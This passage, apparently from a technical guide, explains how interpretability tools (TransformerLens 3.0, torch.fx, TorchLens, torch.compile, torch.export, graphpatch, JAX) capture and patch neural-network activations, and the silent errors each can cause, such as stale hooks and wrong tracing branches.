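Suppose a researcher finds the steering vector (1, 1) at the output of a normalization layer whose scales are 2 and 0.5. In the folded model, the equivalent vector is (0.5, 2). Using (1, 1) there has the same effect as using (2, 0.5) in the original model, which doubles the intended change to the first entry and halves the change to the second. Rescaling the whole vector can't fix this, because (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) point in different directions. A probe's weights need to be multiplied by the scales instead of divided by them, and its threshold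 also has to change if the layer has a learned shift.

Most probes and steering vectors use the residual stream, where folding and centring cause fewer problems. Folding leaves the stream unchanged because it alters only the weights that read from it. Centring does change the stream, but a steering vector has the same effect on a layer-normalized model in either version, because the normalization before each later layer removes the mean. A probe reads the stream without that normalization, so centring can change its result. In the example above, a probe that reads only the first entry gets 5 from the original stream and 2 from the centred one. With a threshold of 4, its result would be positive in one tool and negative in the other for the same prompt and model.

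### Wrapping the original model

Version 3 of TransformerLens, released on 17 April 2026, reversed the library's design. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the single standard implementation "a beautiful design in theory" but says that adding models was the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and every difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs.

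The new class, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own model. An *architecture adapter* identifies which parts of that model are the embedding, blocks, attention, MLPs and normalization layers, and the bridge puts hook points around them. Each architecture now needs an adapter rather than a new implementation.

At release, the bridge supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out. Bryce Meyer, who designed much of the new system, said in an earlier update on the funding site Manifund that version 2 supported 200 models. The 9,000 figure counts models that an existing adapter should be able to load. TransformerLens keeps a separate record of which ones somebody has verified.

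The bridge leaves Hugging Face's weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which by default folds and centres them as HookedTransformer did. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this mode for attributing logits to components and advises against it for comparing logits with Hugging Face's. The call overwrites the weights in memory, and the user can only restore them by reloading the model.

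The bridge renames hook points. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering the first block, is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, with the old name kept as an alias. TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about when the aliases work. The migration guide shows an old name in use on a bridge without mentioning any further step, but according to the page on compatibility mode, the old names register only after that mode is enabled. Enabling it with `no_processing=True` registers the names without changing the weights. A researcher moving an old notebook has to decide separately whether to process the weights, because an old name on an unprocessed bridge returns an uncentred stream.

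An alias also doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention (old name `hook_resid_mid`) and once as attention's own output (old name `hook_attn_out`). In the equations of the first section, these are x′ and Attention(Norm(x)), which differ by x. HookedTransformer could put a hook point right after the addition that produces x′. In most Hugging Face models, as in PyTorch's own layers, no module outputs x′, so a wrapper has no single place to replace it. To test whether a site holds the stream, a researcher can replace its values at every position with those from another prompt of the same length. Everything later in the model depends only on the stream, so the output should match the other prompt's. If it doesn't, the replacement missed a later computation that uses the stream,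 or the site holds something else.

Version 3 also dropped four loading options: `n_devices` and `move_to_device`, which place a model on GPUs; `first_n_layers`, which loads only part of it; and `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum input length. By June 2026 `n_devices` and `n_ctx` were back. The bridge still can't start a run halfway through the model from a saved residual stream, as HookedTransformer can, and raises an error if a user tries. This is because Hugging Face's code now runs the loop over layers, and TransformerLens's maintainers have rejected the available workarounds as fragile or liable to corrupt the model's state.

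### Maintenance against a shared vocabulary

Evan Lloyd, who wrote graphpatch, objected to hook points before the reversal. He granted that they worked well enough for models somebody had already converted, but he found them "hard to maintain" and disliked the upfront work for every new model. Larson's account of versions 1 and 2 largely supports his view. Adapters reduce the work, but someone still has to write each one, and an adapter with a wrong setting can produce wrong numbers just as a faulty copy can.

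The argument for hook points is that they gave researchers a common vocabulary. If two papers report an effect at `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`, a reader knows that both refer to the attention pattern after softmax in the sixth block (counting starts at zero), even if the original models name their parts differently. A separate interpretability library written in Rust, candle-mi, copies these names, and a commenter on the Manifund page counted over 500 public repositories that rely on TransformerLens.

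This is a good reason to keep the names, and version 3 mostly does. It is a weaker reason to keep the rewritten models, because an adapter can provide the same names. Shared names also make results comparable only if the values they return are comparable, and in the folding example one name can return 3 or 1.5. Some architectures don't fit the names. Several DeepSeek models compress keys and values together, so the bridge has no separate inputs for them. OLMo 2 normalizes at a different place in the block, so some of the old names refer to a different part of the residual stream. A paper that reports a site therefore needs to give the library version and the weight processing along with the name.

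### Telling a bug from rounding error

Even a correct reimplementation of a model rarely reproduces the original's outputs exactly. Computers round after each operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and two implementations of the same model usually add numbers in different orders. A maintainer who finds a difference of 0.00003 between two sets of logits has to decide whether it comes from rounding or from a mistake.

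TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical values for the largest difference between the bridge and Hugging Face. In float32, a number format with about seven significant digits, this difference is usually below 0.00005, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In bfloat16, which keeps only two or three digits, differences up to 0.01 are normal.

Thresholds like these can miss real bugs. Suppose a copy uses an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ where the original has 10⁻⁶. For an input with a variance of 1, this changes the normalized value by about 0.0000045, well within the usual noise.

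The *float64 test* distinguishes rounding error from a bug. The maintainer runs both models again in float64, which keeps about sixteen digits. This shrinks rounding errors by a factor of roughly 500 million, but the error from a wrong constant stays about the same. If a difference of 0.00003 falls to around 10⁻¹³, it was rounding, and if it stays near 0.00003, there is a bug. Both models have to run in float64 because a model left in float32 would still add its own rounding error.

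The test should start with weight processing off, because centring the unembedding shifts the logits by design, so they differ even in float64 when nothing is wrong. If the outputs match without processing but not with it, the maintainer can turn on the processing steps one at a time and compare probabilities, which none of the steps should change.

To find a bug, the maintainer compares the two models' activations layer by layer and looks for the first difference. TransformerLens recommends starting with a single token, which exposes most adapter bugs, and then trying longer inputs. Longer inputs are needed because a single token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 however wrong the scores are, so a mistake in how the model encodes positions into queries and keys stays hidden.

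Rounding can also cause large differences in a correct copy. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLPs and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change which MLP runs, and the outputs then differ by much more than the original error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002 in half precision. It suggests skipping the weight processing or using a more precise number format.

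## Symbolic tracing and recording every operation

Forward hooks and hook points depend on modules, but *symbolic tracing* recovers the graph of operations from the model's ordinary code. It runs the code once on placeholder objects, which record each operation instead of computing it.

PyTorch's tool for this is torch.fx, or fx for short. Reed and colleagues built it for people who convert models or make them faster, but some of those people, like interpretability researchers, needed values that no module returns. For example, quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and an engineer may need to measure the output of a plain addition to choose the precision well.

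### From placeholders to a graph

The placeholders are objects of a class called Proxy. When fx traces the running example, it passes a Proxy to `forward` in place of x. At `self.W1(x)`, fx intercepts the module call, records it as a *node* in the graph and returns a new Proxy that stands for W1's output. ReLU isn't a module here, but PyTorch's functions check whether an argument has a method called `__torch_function__` and, if it does, hand the call to that method. Proxy has this method and uses it to record the ReLU. It also has its own versions of `.sum()` and `+`, which record themselves in the same way. The result is this list:

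```
name     type            calls        inputs
x        placeholder
w1       call_module     W1           x
relu     call_function   torch.relu   w1
w2       call_module     W2           relu
sum_1    call_method     sum          relu
add      call_function   +            w2, sum_1
output   output                       add
```

ReLU and the sum, which were missing from the tree of modules, now have nodes of their own. Every fx graph consists of six types of node:

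| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `placeholder` | An input to the model |
| `get_attr` | Fetches a weight or another stored tensor |
| `call_module` | Calls a module |
| `call_function` | Calls a plain function or an operator such as + |
| `call_method` | Calls a method on a value, as in `h.sum()` |
| `output` | The value that the model returns |

The running example has no `get_attr` node because its code never uses a weight directly. It would have one if `forward` contained `self.W1.weight`.

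Finally, fx turns the graph back into Python code and makes that code the `forward` method of a new module. Leaving out some lines that free memory, the new method is:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    w1 = self.W1(x)
    relu = torch.relu(w1)
    w2 = self.W2(relu)
    sum_1 = relu.sum()
    add = w2 + sum_1
    return add
```

This is an ordinary PyTorch module, so a researcher can run it, step through it in a debugger or trace it again.

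### Changing h for both consumers

With a pre-hook on W2, the sum kept the old h and the block returned 19. In the graph, both `w2` and `sum_1` take `relu` as their input, so a change to the `relu` node affects both:

```python
def set_h(old):
    return torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0])

traced = torch.fx.symbolic_trace(block)
for node in traced.graph.nodes:
    if node.target is torch.relu:
        node.target = set_h
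traced.recompile()
traced(torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0]))    # returns 24
```

The call to `recompile`, which regenerates the Python code from the edited graph, is easy to forget. Without it, the module keeps running the old code and returns 4. The researcher could then see the edit in the graph and conclude that h doesn't matter.

The `Interpreter` class in Reed and colleagues' library, according to its documentation, runs a graph one node at a time. It can keep every intermediate value for inspection, and it can use supplied values for chosen nodes instead of computing them. If `relu` is given the value (5, 2), the interpreter returns 24 without any edit to the graph. With (2, 1), the value of h from the second input, it returns the correct patched answer of 10.

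Tracing could be very useful for transformers. The addition that produces the residual stream between attention and the MLP is a node in the traced graph, so a researcher can replace the stream there for every later step. The product inside Llama's gated MLP is also a node. If the code calls one `nn.ReLU` module three times, each call has its own node.

All of this depends on getting the graph in the first place.

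### Code that fx refuses to trace

A Proxy contains no numbers, so fx cannot determine which branch to record when a function returns relu(x) if the entries of x add up to more than zero and −x otherwise. It raises an error that points to the line with the `if`. TorchDynamo, the newer capture system that graphpatch uses, can often work around such a branch.

Loops cause the same problem if their length depends on the input. fx can record a loop over a fixed list of layers by recording each layer in turn, but it can't record a loop that generates text until the model produces an end marker. It also raises errors for calls that need a real value, such as `len(x)` or `int(x)`. A user can register such a function with `torch.fx.wrap`, so that fx records it as a single node without tracing the operations inside it.

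Even a test of the input's shape can stop a trace, because fx represents the shape with a Proxy too. In the forum thread *Torch.fx for torch.nn.Transformer*, a user got the control-flow error from PyTorch's built-in transformer. Three years later, someone replied that it still didn't work and asked whether there was a workaround.

Hugging Face dealt with this by writing its own tracer, which was in `utils/fx.py` in version 4.35 of its Transformers library. A version of this tracer, called HFTracer, also appears in LLM Compressor, a library for shrinking language models. According to LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.pipelines.sequential.transformers_helpers*, its placeholders carry metadata that lets them get through some branches that depend on data. However, the resulting graph may be valid only for inputs that match the metadata.

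Current versions of Transformers may no longer include the tracer. The library has removed `is_torch_fx_available`, a function that checked whether fx was installed, and a GitHub bug report lists two DeepSeek models whose code broke as a result. This doesn't show that the tracer was removed too, because the function became unnecessary once every supported version of PyTorch included fx. A researcher can check for the tracer by trying to import `transformers.utils.fx`.

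Some developers avoid the problem by accepting a partial graph. vLLM, an engine for running language models quickly, uses fx to trace the `forward` method of a single module. It then looks for known patterns among the nodes and rewrites the matching calls, leaving the rest as normal Python.

### Traces that succeed and are wrong

With an error, the researcher at least knows that the graph is missing. Reed and colleagues contrast fx with `torch.jit.trace`, an older PyTorch tool that records the operations performed on a real example input. If someone traces the function above with an example whose entries sum to more than zero, the tool records the ReLU branch. The recorded graph then applies ReLU to every later input, including those whose signs should have been flipped.

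Reed and colleagues argue that symbolic tracing can't pick a branch by accident like this, because the information needed to choose isn't there during the trace. That is true when Python has to convert a Proxy to true or false. But it isn't true of every test. Suppose the running example had an optional argument:

```python
def forward(self, x, no_sum=None):
    h = torch.relu(self.W1(x))
    if no_sum is None:
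        return self.W2(h) + h.sum()
    return self.W2(h)
```

On the input (1, 2), with nothing passed for `no_sum`, the original block returns 4. During tracing, fx passes a Proxy for each argument. A Proxy is not None, and Python's `is` compares two objects without running any of their code, so Proxy cannot raise an error. The trace therefore follows the last line and leaves out the sum. The traced block returns 2 for the same call, without raising an exception.

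Optional arguments of this kind are common in transformer code, which often checks whether the caller supplied an attention mask. The wrong path will often crash later, when the code tries to do arithmetic with None. Rather than rely on a crash, the researcher can fix the argument during tracing with `concrete_args={"no_sum": None}`. The graph then covers only that case, and studying the other one requires a second trace.

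Ordinary Python values can also become outdated, because fx copies them into the graph as constants. In one of the paper's examples, `math.pi` becomes 3.141592653589793 in the generated code. This is harmless because π never changes. But if a model's code multiplies a steering vector by a number stored as `self.strength`, changing that number after tracing doesn't affect the traced model, so a plot of its behaviour against steering strength would be flat.

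If the code calls `torch.randn` to add random noise, fx calls it once during the trace and stores the result, so every later run adds the same noise.

Freezing the training flag is perhaps the easiest of these mistakes to make. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training and should return its input unchanged during evaluation. Code that calls dropout as a function usually passes it `self.training`, and fx records the value of that flag at the time of tracing. An example in the fx documentation traces a model in training mode and then switches it to evaluation mode, but all 15 output entries still differ from the input. Switching to evaluation mode before tracing prevents this. So does using the `nn.Dropout` module, because fx keeps it as a module call that follows the current mode.

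### Modules that stay closed

By default, fx does not trace inside the modules that come with PyTorch, apart from simple containers. It records each one as a single `call_module` node, known as a *leaf*. This keeps the graph readable, and for a linear layer it omits little detail. But `nn.MultiheadAttention` is also a leaf, so the graph has no node for the attention pattern or for the stack of head outputs. A researcher can override the `is_leaf_module` method to make fx trace inside such modules, but their code may contain branches that fx can't handle.

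The choice of leaves greatly affects the size of the graph. Reed and colleagues count 445 operations for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and their listing shows its first convolution split into a weight fetch and a function call. With the default leaves, the same network has fewer than 200 nodes. Two papers may therefore report quite different graphs for the same model.

### Hooks and fx in vision libraries

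Vision researchers have long needed to read a model's intermediate values, which they call features, to pass them to other networks. Torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, uses fx for this. Its `create_feature_extractor` function traces the model, turns the requested nodes into outputs, removes the operations those outputs don't depend on and generates a new module.

Torchvision gives each node a path through the module tree so that users can tell where an operation belongs. For example, `layer4.2.relu_2` is the third use of ReLU in one block of ResNet-50. Users can shorten this to `layer4`, which selects the last operation that runs inside the layer. PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* warns that the last operation's output may not be the one the user wants, particularly if the layer has several outputs, and recommends checking the source code.

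PyTorch's *Feature Extraction in TorchVision using Torch FX* (2021) compares the extractor with hooks. The first four rows below come from that comparison, in which fx matches or outperforms hooks on every point. The last row comes from a separate discussion of fx's limitations in the same source.

| | Hooks | fx |
|---|---|---|
| Works without editing the model's code | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches any operation | Module outputs only | Yes |
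| Skips steps after the last requested value | No | Yes |
| Works with TorchScript | No | Yes |
| Works if branches depend on the data | Yes | No |

TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for running models outside Python, matters less now. In February 2026, the developers of timm, a large collection of image models, removed some of its TorchScript code to prepare for PyTorch officially retiring the format, according to the release notes in *PyTorch Image Models*. The row on branches is probably the most important for interpretability. Skipping later steps saves time when a researcher only wants to read an early layer, but those steps must run for an intervention's effect to reach the output.

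Deleting steps can also change what the extractor returns. Torchvision's ResNets apply ReLU in place, overwriting the output of the preceding normalization layer. If a researcher requests only `bn1`, the first normalization layer, the extractor deletes the ReLU and returns the correct values, including negative ones. If they request `bn1` and `layer4` together, the ReLU has to run, and it replaces the negative values in the `bn1` tensor with zeros before the extractor returns it. Reed and colleagues chose not to define how fx treats operations that overwrite tensors, because tracking shared memory would have made the library much more complicated. Setting `inplace=False` on the ReLU modules avoids the problem.

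Timm has offered feature extractors based on both fx and hooks. An old copy of its source code on Hugging Face contains both in separate files, and the fx version lists modules and functions that fx should not trace into. The forum thread *TraceError* shows why somebody might want the hook version. A user tried to read attention values from a timm model, and fx failed on a function that calculates padding. Wrapping that function let the trace finish, but torchvision then reported that the requested node, an attention dropout module, wasn't in the model, apparently because the model never calls it.

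The person helping suggested forward hooks, which avoid the tracing error but collect nothing if the module never runs. The failure made fx more useful here, because the missing node is the sort of evidence needed by the user whose `out_proj` hook collected nothing. However, fx can provide that evidence only for code it has traced into.

Since 24 October 2026, every timm model has also supported `forward_intermediates()`, a method in the model's own code that returns intermediate features. Like a hook point, it doesn't depend on a successful trace, but developers had to add it to each model family, and it returns only the features they chose.

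### Recording a real run with TorchLens

A tool can also record the operations while the model runs on real data. TorchLens does this by wrapping each of PyTorch's functions. When the model's code calls `torch.relu`, the wrapper calls the real function, saves the result and where the inputs came from, and returns the result to the model. For the running example on (1, 2), the record contains the five operations from the first section and their values: (−1, 2), (0, 2), 2, 2 and 4.

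Because the values are real, Python can evaluate every `if` and finish every loop. The optional argument that fx handled incorrectly causes no trouble, since `no_sum` is None. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) designed the package to extract the result of every operation in any PyTorch model, and an early description, PyPI's *TorchLens*, demonstrates it on a recurrent model, which applies the same step repeatedly to a sequence. The 2023 version also included a procedure for checking that the saved activations were correct. In the running example, such a check could recompute W2 and the sum from the saved h and confirm that the result is still 4.

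TorchLens originally read and drew a model's computation. By 2026 it could also change that computation. SourcePulse's *torchlens* lists interventions during a run among its features, along with recording gradients. Wrapping functions is well suited to interventions. If the wrapper around `torch.relu` returns (5, 2), the model's code stores that tensor as h, both consumers use it, and the block returns 24.

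The main limitation is that the record describes only one run. For the function that returns either relu(x) or −x, the record of a run on a positive input doesn't show that the other branch exists. The graph from fx should hold for many inputs but may be wrong for some of them.

Activation patching needs the same operation in two different runs. If the model branches, the third ReLU in one record might not correspond to the third ReLU in the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, different prompts can activate different MLPs. Matching operations by number alone could insert an activation from one expert into another, and PyTorch will not raise an error if the shapes agree. The researcher has to compare the two records first, or match operations by the module that contains them.

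TorchLens also works at the level of Python functions, in eager execution. It can record the operations inside a linear layer or an attention module written in Python. But if the model computes attention with a single built-in function, TorchLens records only one entry for it, and the attention pattern is as inaccessible as it was with hooks.

Recording every operation also takes a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head's attention pattern has a million entries, so the patterns alone contain about a billion numbers and take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. That is manageable for one prompt but not for thousands, so a researcher working at that scale would normally use a full record to find the right operation and then save only that operation's output.

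## Capturing the graph with a compiler

Torch.fx stops with an error at a branch that depends on the data, and it can silently take the wrong path when an argument is optional. PyTorch's compiler handles both cases better because it captures the graph while the model runs on real inputs and records the conditions under which that graph is valid. Users turn it on with `torch.compile(model)`, usually to make a model faster, but interpretability tools can also use the graph of operations that the compiler's first stage produces.

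### From bytecode to a graph

Python translates source code into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions such as "load this variable" or "add these two values", which an interpreter then carries out. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PyTorch 2*, describe TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that captures graphs. It takes over just before the interpreter runs a function. On the first call, TorchDynamo goes through these steps:

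1. It reads the bytecode one instruction at a time and works out what each variable would hold. For a tensor, it tracks the shape and number type but not the contents.
2. When an instruction performs a tensor operation, it adds a node to an fx graph. If the code calls another function or module, TorchDynamo reads that code too, so its operations usually end up in the same graph.
3. It lists its assumptions as *guards*, such as the shape of the input.
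4. It passes the graph to a compiler backend, which turns it into fast code.
5. It writes new bytecode that calls the fast code in place of the original operations, and the interpreter runs that.

On later calls, PyTorch checks the guards and reuses the compiled code if they all hold.

With shortened names, the captured graph for the running example is:

```python
def forward(W1_weight, W2_weight, x):
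    linear = F.linear(x, W1_weight)
    relu = torch.relu(linear)
    linear_1 = F.linear(relu, W2_weight)
    sum_1 = relu.sum()
    add = linear_1 + sum_1
    return (add,)
```

The five operations are the same as in the fx graph, but W1 and W2 are no longer module calls. TorchDynamo has read the code inside them and made their weights inputs to the graph.

### Guards and graph breaks

In the previous section, one version of the block had an optional argument, `no_sum=None`, and fx left out the sum because the placeholder it used for that argument was not None. TorchDynamo uses the argument's value in the actual call, which is None, so it captures the branch with the sum and the block correctly returns 4. It also adds a guard on the argument. If a later call passes `no_sum=True`, the guard fails and TorchDynamo captures a second graph without the sum.

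Guards also protect against outdated constants. In *Inside torch.compile Guards*, Jain (2025) compiles a small module that normalizes its input and adds two numbers, 2 and 5, stored in an ordinary Python object. The graph contains 2 and 5 as constants, as an fx graph would, but the guards check that the object still holds those values. Another guard covers the normalization layer's epsilon, so changing it from 0.00001 to 0.01 triggers recompilation. A steering strength stored on the model would be guarded in the same way, so a plot against strength would no longer be flat.

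The checks take time on every call, about 0.9 milliseconds in Jain's test of a deeply nested model. Users can switch off most of them, but Jain warns that the model may then run an outdated graph without raising an error. By default, PyTorch also stops compiling a function once it has exceeded eight recompilations, and then runs it eagerly whenever no existing graph fits the input.

TorchDynamo can't use guards to choose a branch that depends on a tensor's contents. In the previous section's function, which returns relu(x) or −x depending on the sum of x's entries, it captures the sum and the comparison but doesn't have the values needed to choose a branch. So it makes a *graph break*. It compiles what it has captured so far, lets ordinary Python evaluate the `if`, and resumes capture in a new function that contains the rest of the code. For an input with a positive sum, the researcher gets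 two graphs, one with the sum and comparison and one with the ReLU. The negation appears in a graph only after an input takes the other branch.

TorchDynamo also breaks the graph when it reaches a call to an outside library it can't trace or a conversion of a tensor to a Python number. The captured graphs leave out any work done between them, so a researcher who searches only those graphs may miss part of the model.

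Ansel and colleagues measured how often this happened in three collections of models, using a PyTorch build from August 2023. One collection, TorchBench, contains models from highly cited projects, and the other two are samples of models from Hugging Face and timm.

| | TorchBench | Hugging Face | timm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 80 | 46 | 62 |
| Worked with TorchScript | 36 | 0 | 61 |
| Worked with TorchDynamo | 74 | 46 | 62 |
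| Captured without a graph break | 52 | 41 | 62 |
| Operations captured | 91.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Average graphs per model | 21.1 | 7.7 | 1 |

The averages in the last row don't describe a typical model. Of the 46 Hugging Face models, 41 produced a single graph, so the other five must have averaged about 60 each. The results are more than three years old, and both the compiler and the models have changed since. A tool built on torch.compile still has to check each model, because "worked" includes models that TorchDynamo captured in dozens of pieces.

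### What survives each stage

The later stages make the graph faster to run but harder to read. AOTAutograd, the second stage, adds the backward pass if the user is training the model. It also *decomposes* some operations into simpler ones and replaces operations that overwrite a tensor with ones that create a new tensor. This replacement helps interpretability because the values before and after an in-place ReLU, for example, get separate nodes.

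TorchInductor, the default backend, then *lowers* the graph, which means rewriting each operation as a loop over individual numbers, and merges loops into fused kernels. Ansel and colleagues follow the operation log2(x) through these stages:

| Stage | What log2(x) has become | Link to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo's graph | One operation, log2 | Source line, weight names, module metadata |
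| After decomposition | A natural logarithm, then a multiplication by 1.4427 | The same metadata, if the stage passes it on |
| TorchInductor's loops | Load a number, take its log, multiply | Little in the code itself |
| Generated kernel | Variables `tmp0` to `tmp3` | At best, comments |

TorchDynamo's graph is the easiest of these to relate to the model. In the graph that Jain prints, a comment above the operations gives the file and line of code they came from, and each weight's name includes its path, as in `L_self_modules_norm_parameters_weight_`.

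An operation's `nn_module_stack` metadata, which PyTorch's export code also uses, lists the modules whose code was running when the operation took place. In the running example, the first matrix product has Block and W1 in its list, while the ReLU has only Block. A tool can use these lists to sort thousands of operations by layer and find, for example, the matrix products in layer 12's attention. The list doesn't uniquely identify an operation, because the ReLU, the sum and the final addition all have the same list.

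### One whole graph with torch.export

PyTorch can also capture a graph with `torch.export`, which is for people who want to save a model and run it elsewhere. According to PyTorch's documentation, `torch.compile` falls back to Python when it can't trace something. An exported program has no Python to fall back on, so `torch.export` either captures the whole computation in one graph or raises an error.

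The exported graph contains only custom operations and operations from ATen, PyTorch's internal library of tensor operations. According to PyTorch's 2024 description of the format, each node has the shape and data type of its result, and the graph includes records of the original code.

Export has two modes. In non-strict mode, PyTorch runs the model's code in the normal Python interpreter but replaces every tensor with a *fake tensor*, which has a shape but no contents. Other arguments keep their real values, so `no_sum` is still None and the sum stays in the graph. In strict mode, TorchDynamo analyses the code first. This gives more assurance that the graph is correct, but PyTorch warns that errors are more likely because TorchDynamo supports only part of Python.

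An exported graph is a snapshot. If a researcher changes `self.strength` on the original model after export, the exported program keeps using the old number, whereas torch.compile would detect the change and capture the model again. The graph is also flat, but `torch.export.unflatten` can rebuild the tree of modules from it. By default, a rebuilt module may not take its arguments in the original form. To preserve that form, users have to name the module in the `preserve_module_call_signature` option when they export.

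An error from torch.export is more useful than a partial result from torch.compile to a researcher who wants to search every operation in a model, because the error shows that something is missing.

### Graphpatch and its hierarchy of graphs

Evan Lloyd's graphpatch library uses torch.compile to let researchers patch values that hooks can't reach. graphpatch's *Notes on compilation* describes the result as a hierarchy of graphs that matches the hierarchy of modules. For the running example it would look roughly like this:

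```
Block
├─ x
├─ W1
│  ├─ input
│  ├─ weight
│  ├─ linear
│  └─ output
├─ relu
├─ W2  (same parts as W1)
├─ sum
├─ add
└─ output
```

This keeps the familiar names of the module tree and adds the operations the tree is missing. Setting `relu` to (5, 2) changes h for both W2 and the sum, so the block returns 24. The weights are also nodes, and a researcher can patch them for a single run.

A path through the hierarchy identifies each value. In graphpatch's demonstration of ROME, for example, `model.layers_8.mlp.down_proj.output` is the output of the last MLP matrix in Llama's ninth layer. Names such as `add` are less informative, so every node has a `_code` attribute that shows the line of the model's source code that produced it. The hierarchy also shows each value's shape, but the shapes come from the example input the researcher supplied and may differ for a longer prompt.

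Graphpatch treats repeated calls to a module separately. One of its test models returns `self.linear(x)` and `self.linear(x + 1)`. A researcher can refer to these calls as `linear_0` and `linear_1`, and can add 1 to the first output while setting the second to zero. With a forward hook, the researcher would have to count calls to tell them apart.

If a module doesn't compile, graphpatch by default wraps the original in an `OpaqueGraphModule` without a warning. This wrapper exposes only the module's inputs, outputs, weights and buffers (stored tensors that training doesn't change). Lloyd chose this default because torch.compile was "still new and somewhat rough to use in practice".

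The fallback can mislead researchers in some experiments but not others. If a researcher asks for a particular operation inside the opaque module, graphpatch raises an exception because the path doesn't exist. But suppose the researcher sets every available node to zero in turn and ranks the nodes by their effect on the output. If the model's attention code didn't compile, the ranking will include hundreds of operations inside the MLPs and none inside attention. The researcher could conclude that the most important internal steps are all in the MLPs, even though the experiment never tested the operations inside attention. Similarly, if a researcher compares two models and attention compiles in only one, the other will appear to have no influential attention patterns.

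Setting `error_on_compilation_failure` turns the fallback into an error. Printing the hierarchy also works, since it shows which modules are opaque.

A user can also write the missing graph by hand. Graphpatch does this for a type of linear layer that stores its weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. The handwritten graph multiplies each integer by a stored scale and divides by 127, so an integer of 64 with a scale of 0.5 becomes a weight of about 0.25. Researchers can then patch these weights like any others. As with TransformerLens' adapters, the result is accurate only if the handwritten part is.

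### Hooks in a compiled model

Early versions of torch.compile ignored forward hooks because TorchDynamo traced a module's `forward` method directly. PyTorch's *Support nn.Module forward hooks in torchdynamo (#92125)* fixed this by making TorchDynamo trace `__call__`, the method that runs the hooks. A hook that exists when TorchDynamo captures the model now becomes part of the graph. If the hook saves an activation in a dictionary, TorchDynamo updates the dictionary after the graph has run.

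Some modules remained a problem because TorchDynamo recorded each one as a single call without tracing the code inside it. PyTorch's *Graph-break on allowed modules if they have hooks (#97184)* explains that hooks on these modules ran during tracing, but only their tensor operations were kept in the compiled program. A hook that printed an activation and doubled it would have printed once, during tracing, but doubled the activation on every run. If such a module has hooks, PyTorch now makes a graph break there and runs the module outside the compiled code.

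The remaining difficulty is detecting hooks that change after capture. This requires guards on every module's list of hooks, but most users have no hooks. PyTorch's *Add dynamo config skip_nnmodule_hook_guards (#97830)* therefore let users turn these guards off, and *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)* turned them off by default. PyTorch accepted that the second change could cause "silent correctness issues" for users who modify or remove hooks later.

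Suppose a researcher compiles the running example and runs it once on (1, 2) to get a baseline of 4. The researcher then adds the hook on W1 that returns (5, 2). The uncompiled block would return 24, but the compiled block still returns 4, so the researcher wrongly concludes that h has no effect on the output. If the hook was instead present during capture, removing it later would not change the output, and the researcher would mistake 24 for the baseline.

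In a real experiment, this error may make the same patch appear to work on some prompts and not on others. A prompt of a new length can fail a shape guard, and TorchDynamo then captures the model again, including any hooks it has at that moment.

PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about whether a compiled model detects later changes to its hooks. Constable describes guards that detect added and removed hooks and trigger a recompilation in *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, part of an undated preview of the documentation for the main development branch. But Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* from the version 2.14 documentation, describes the hook guards as off by default, so PyTorch doesn't detect later changes. The documentation for versions 2.1 and 2.8 agrees with the 2.14 text, and the guards are off in the source code for version 2.6.0, where a comment describes the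 setting as unsafe. Researchers using a released version from 2.1 to 2.14 should assume that a compiled model ignores hooks added later. They can check by printing `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards`, where True means that the guards are off.

Jain's list of guards for the small normalization module is consistent with this. None of the guards covers the module's own hooks, but one checks whether someone has replaced the normalization layer's `forward` method. Monkey-patching that method would therefore cause a recompilation, while adding a forward hook to the same layer would not.

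There are several ways around the problem:

- Register all hooks before compiling and leave them in place.
- Set `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to False before compiling and accept slower calls.
- Call `torch.compiler.reset()` after changing hooks, which discards the compiled graphs.
- Run the model without torch.compile.

Users can exclude a hook from compilation if it contains code TorchDynamo can't trace. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user who wanted to run C code from hooks marked them with `torch._dynamo.disable`, which makes them run in ordinary Python while PyTorch compiles other parts of the model. Marking hooks this way doesn't help PyTorch detect hooks added later.

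Backward hooks generally work, but the hooks for a series of modules run together at the end rather than one by one, because PyTorch computes all the gradients for a compiled graph in one step.

### JAX and the jaxpr

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, relies on captured graphs much more than PyTorch does. To compile a function, JAX runs it on placeholders and records the operations in a form called a *jaxpr*. The function `jax.make_jaxpr` prints it. Without type information, the running example becomes approximately:

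```
b = dot_general W1 a
c = max b 0.0
d = dot_general W2 c
e = reduce_sum c
f = add d e
```

Here `a` is the input and `c` is h. The method resembles fx's, but JAX can use it routinely because users write their code to suit it. Ansel and colleagues note that `jax.jit`, the function that compiles code, doesn't support Python branches that depend on data. It is also meant for *pure* functions, whose only effect is to return a result computed from their inputs.

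A PyTorch-style hook breaks the second rule because it changes something outside the function. Suppose a hook appends an activation to a Python list. Under `jax.jit`, the hook runs only while JAX is tracing, when the activation is a placeholder without numbers. The list receives that placeholder, and later runs add nothing. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) gives this conflict between hooks and pure functions as a reason such analysis has been harder in JAX.

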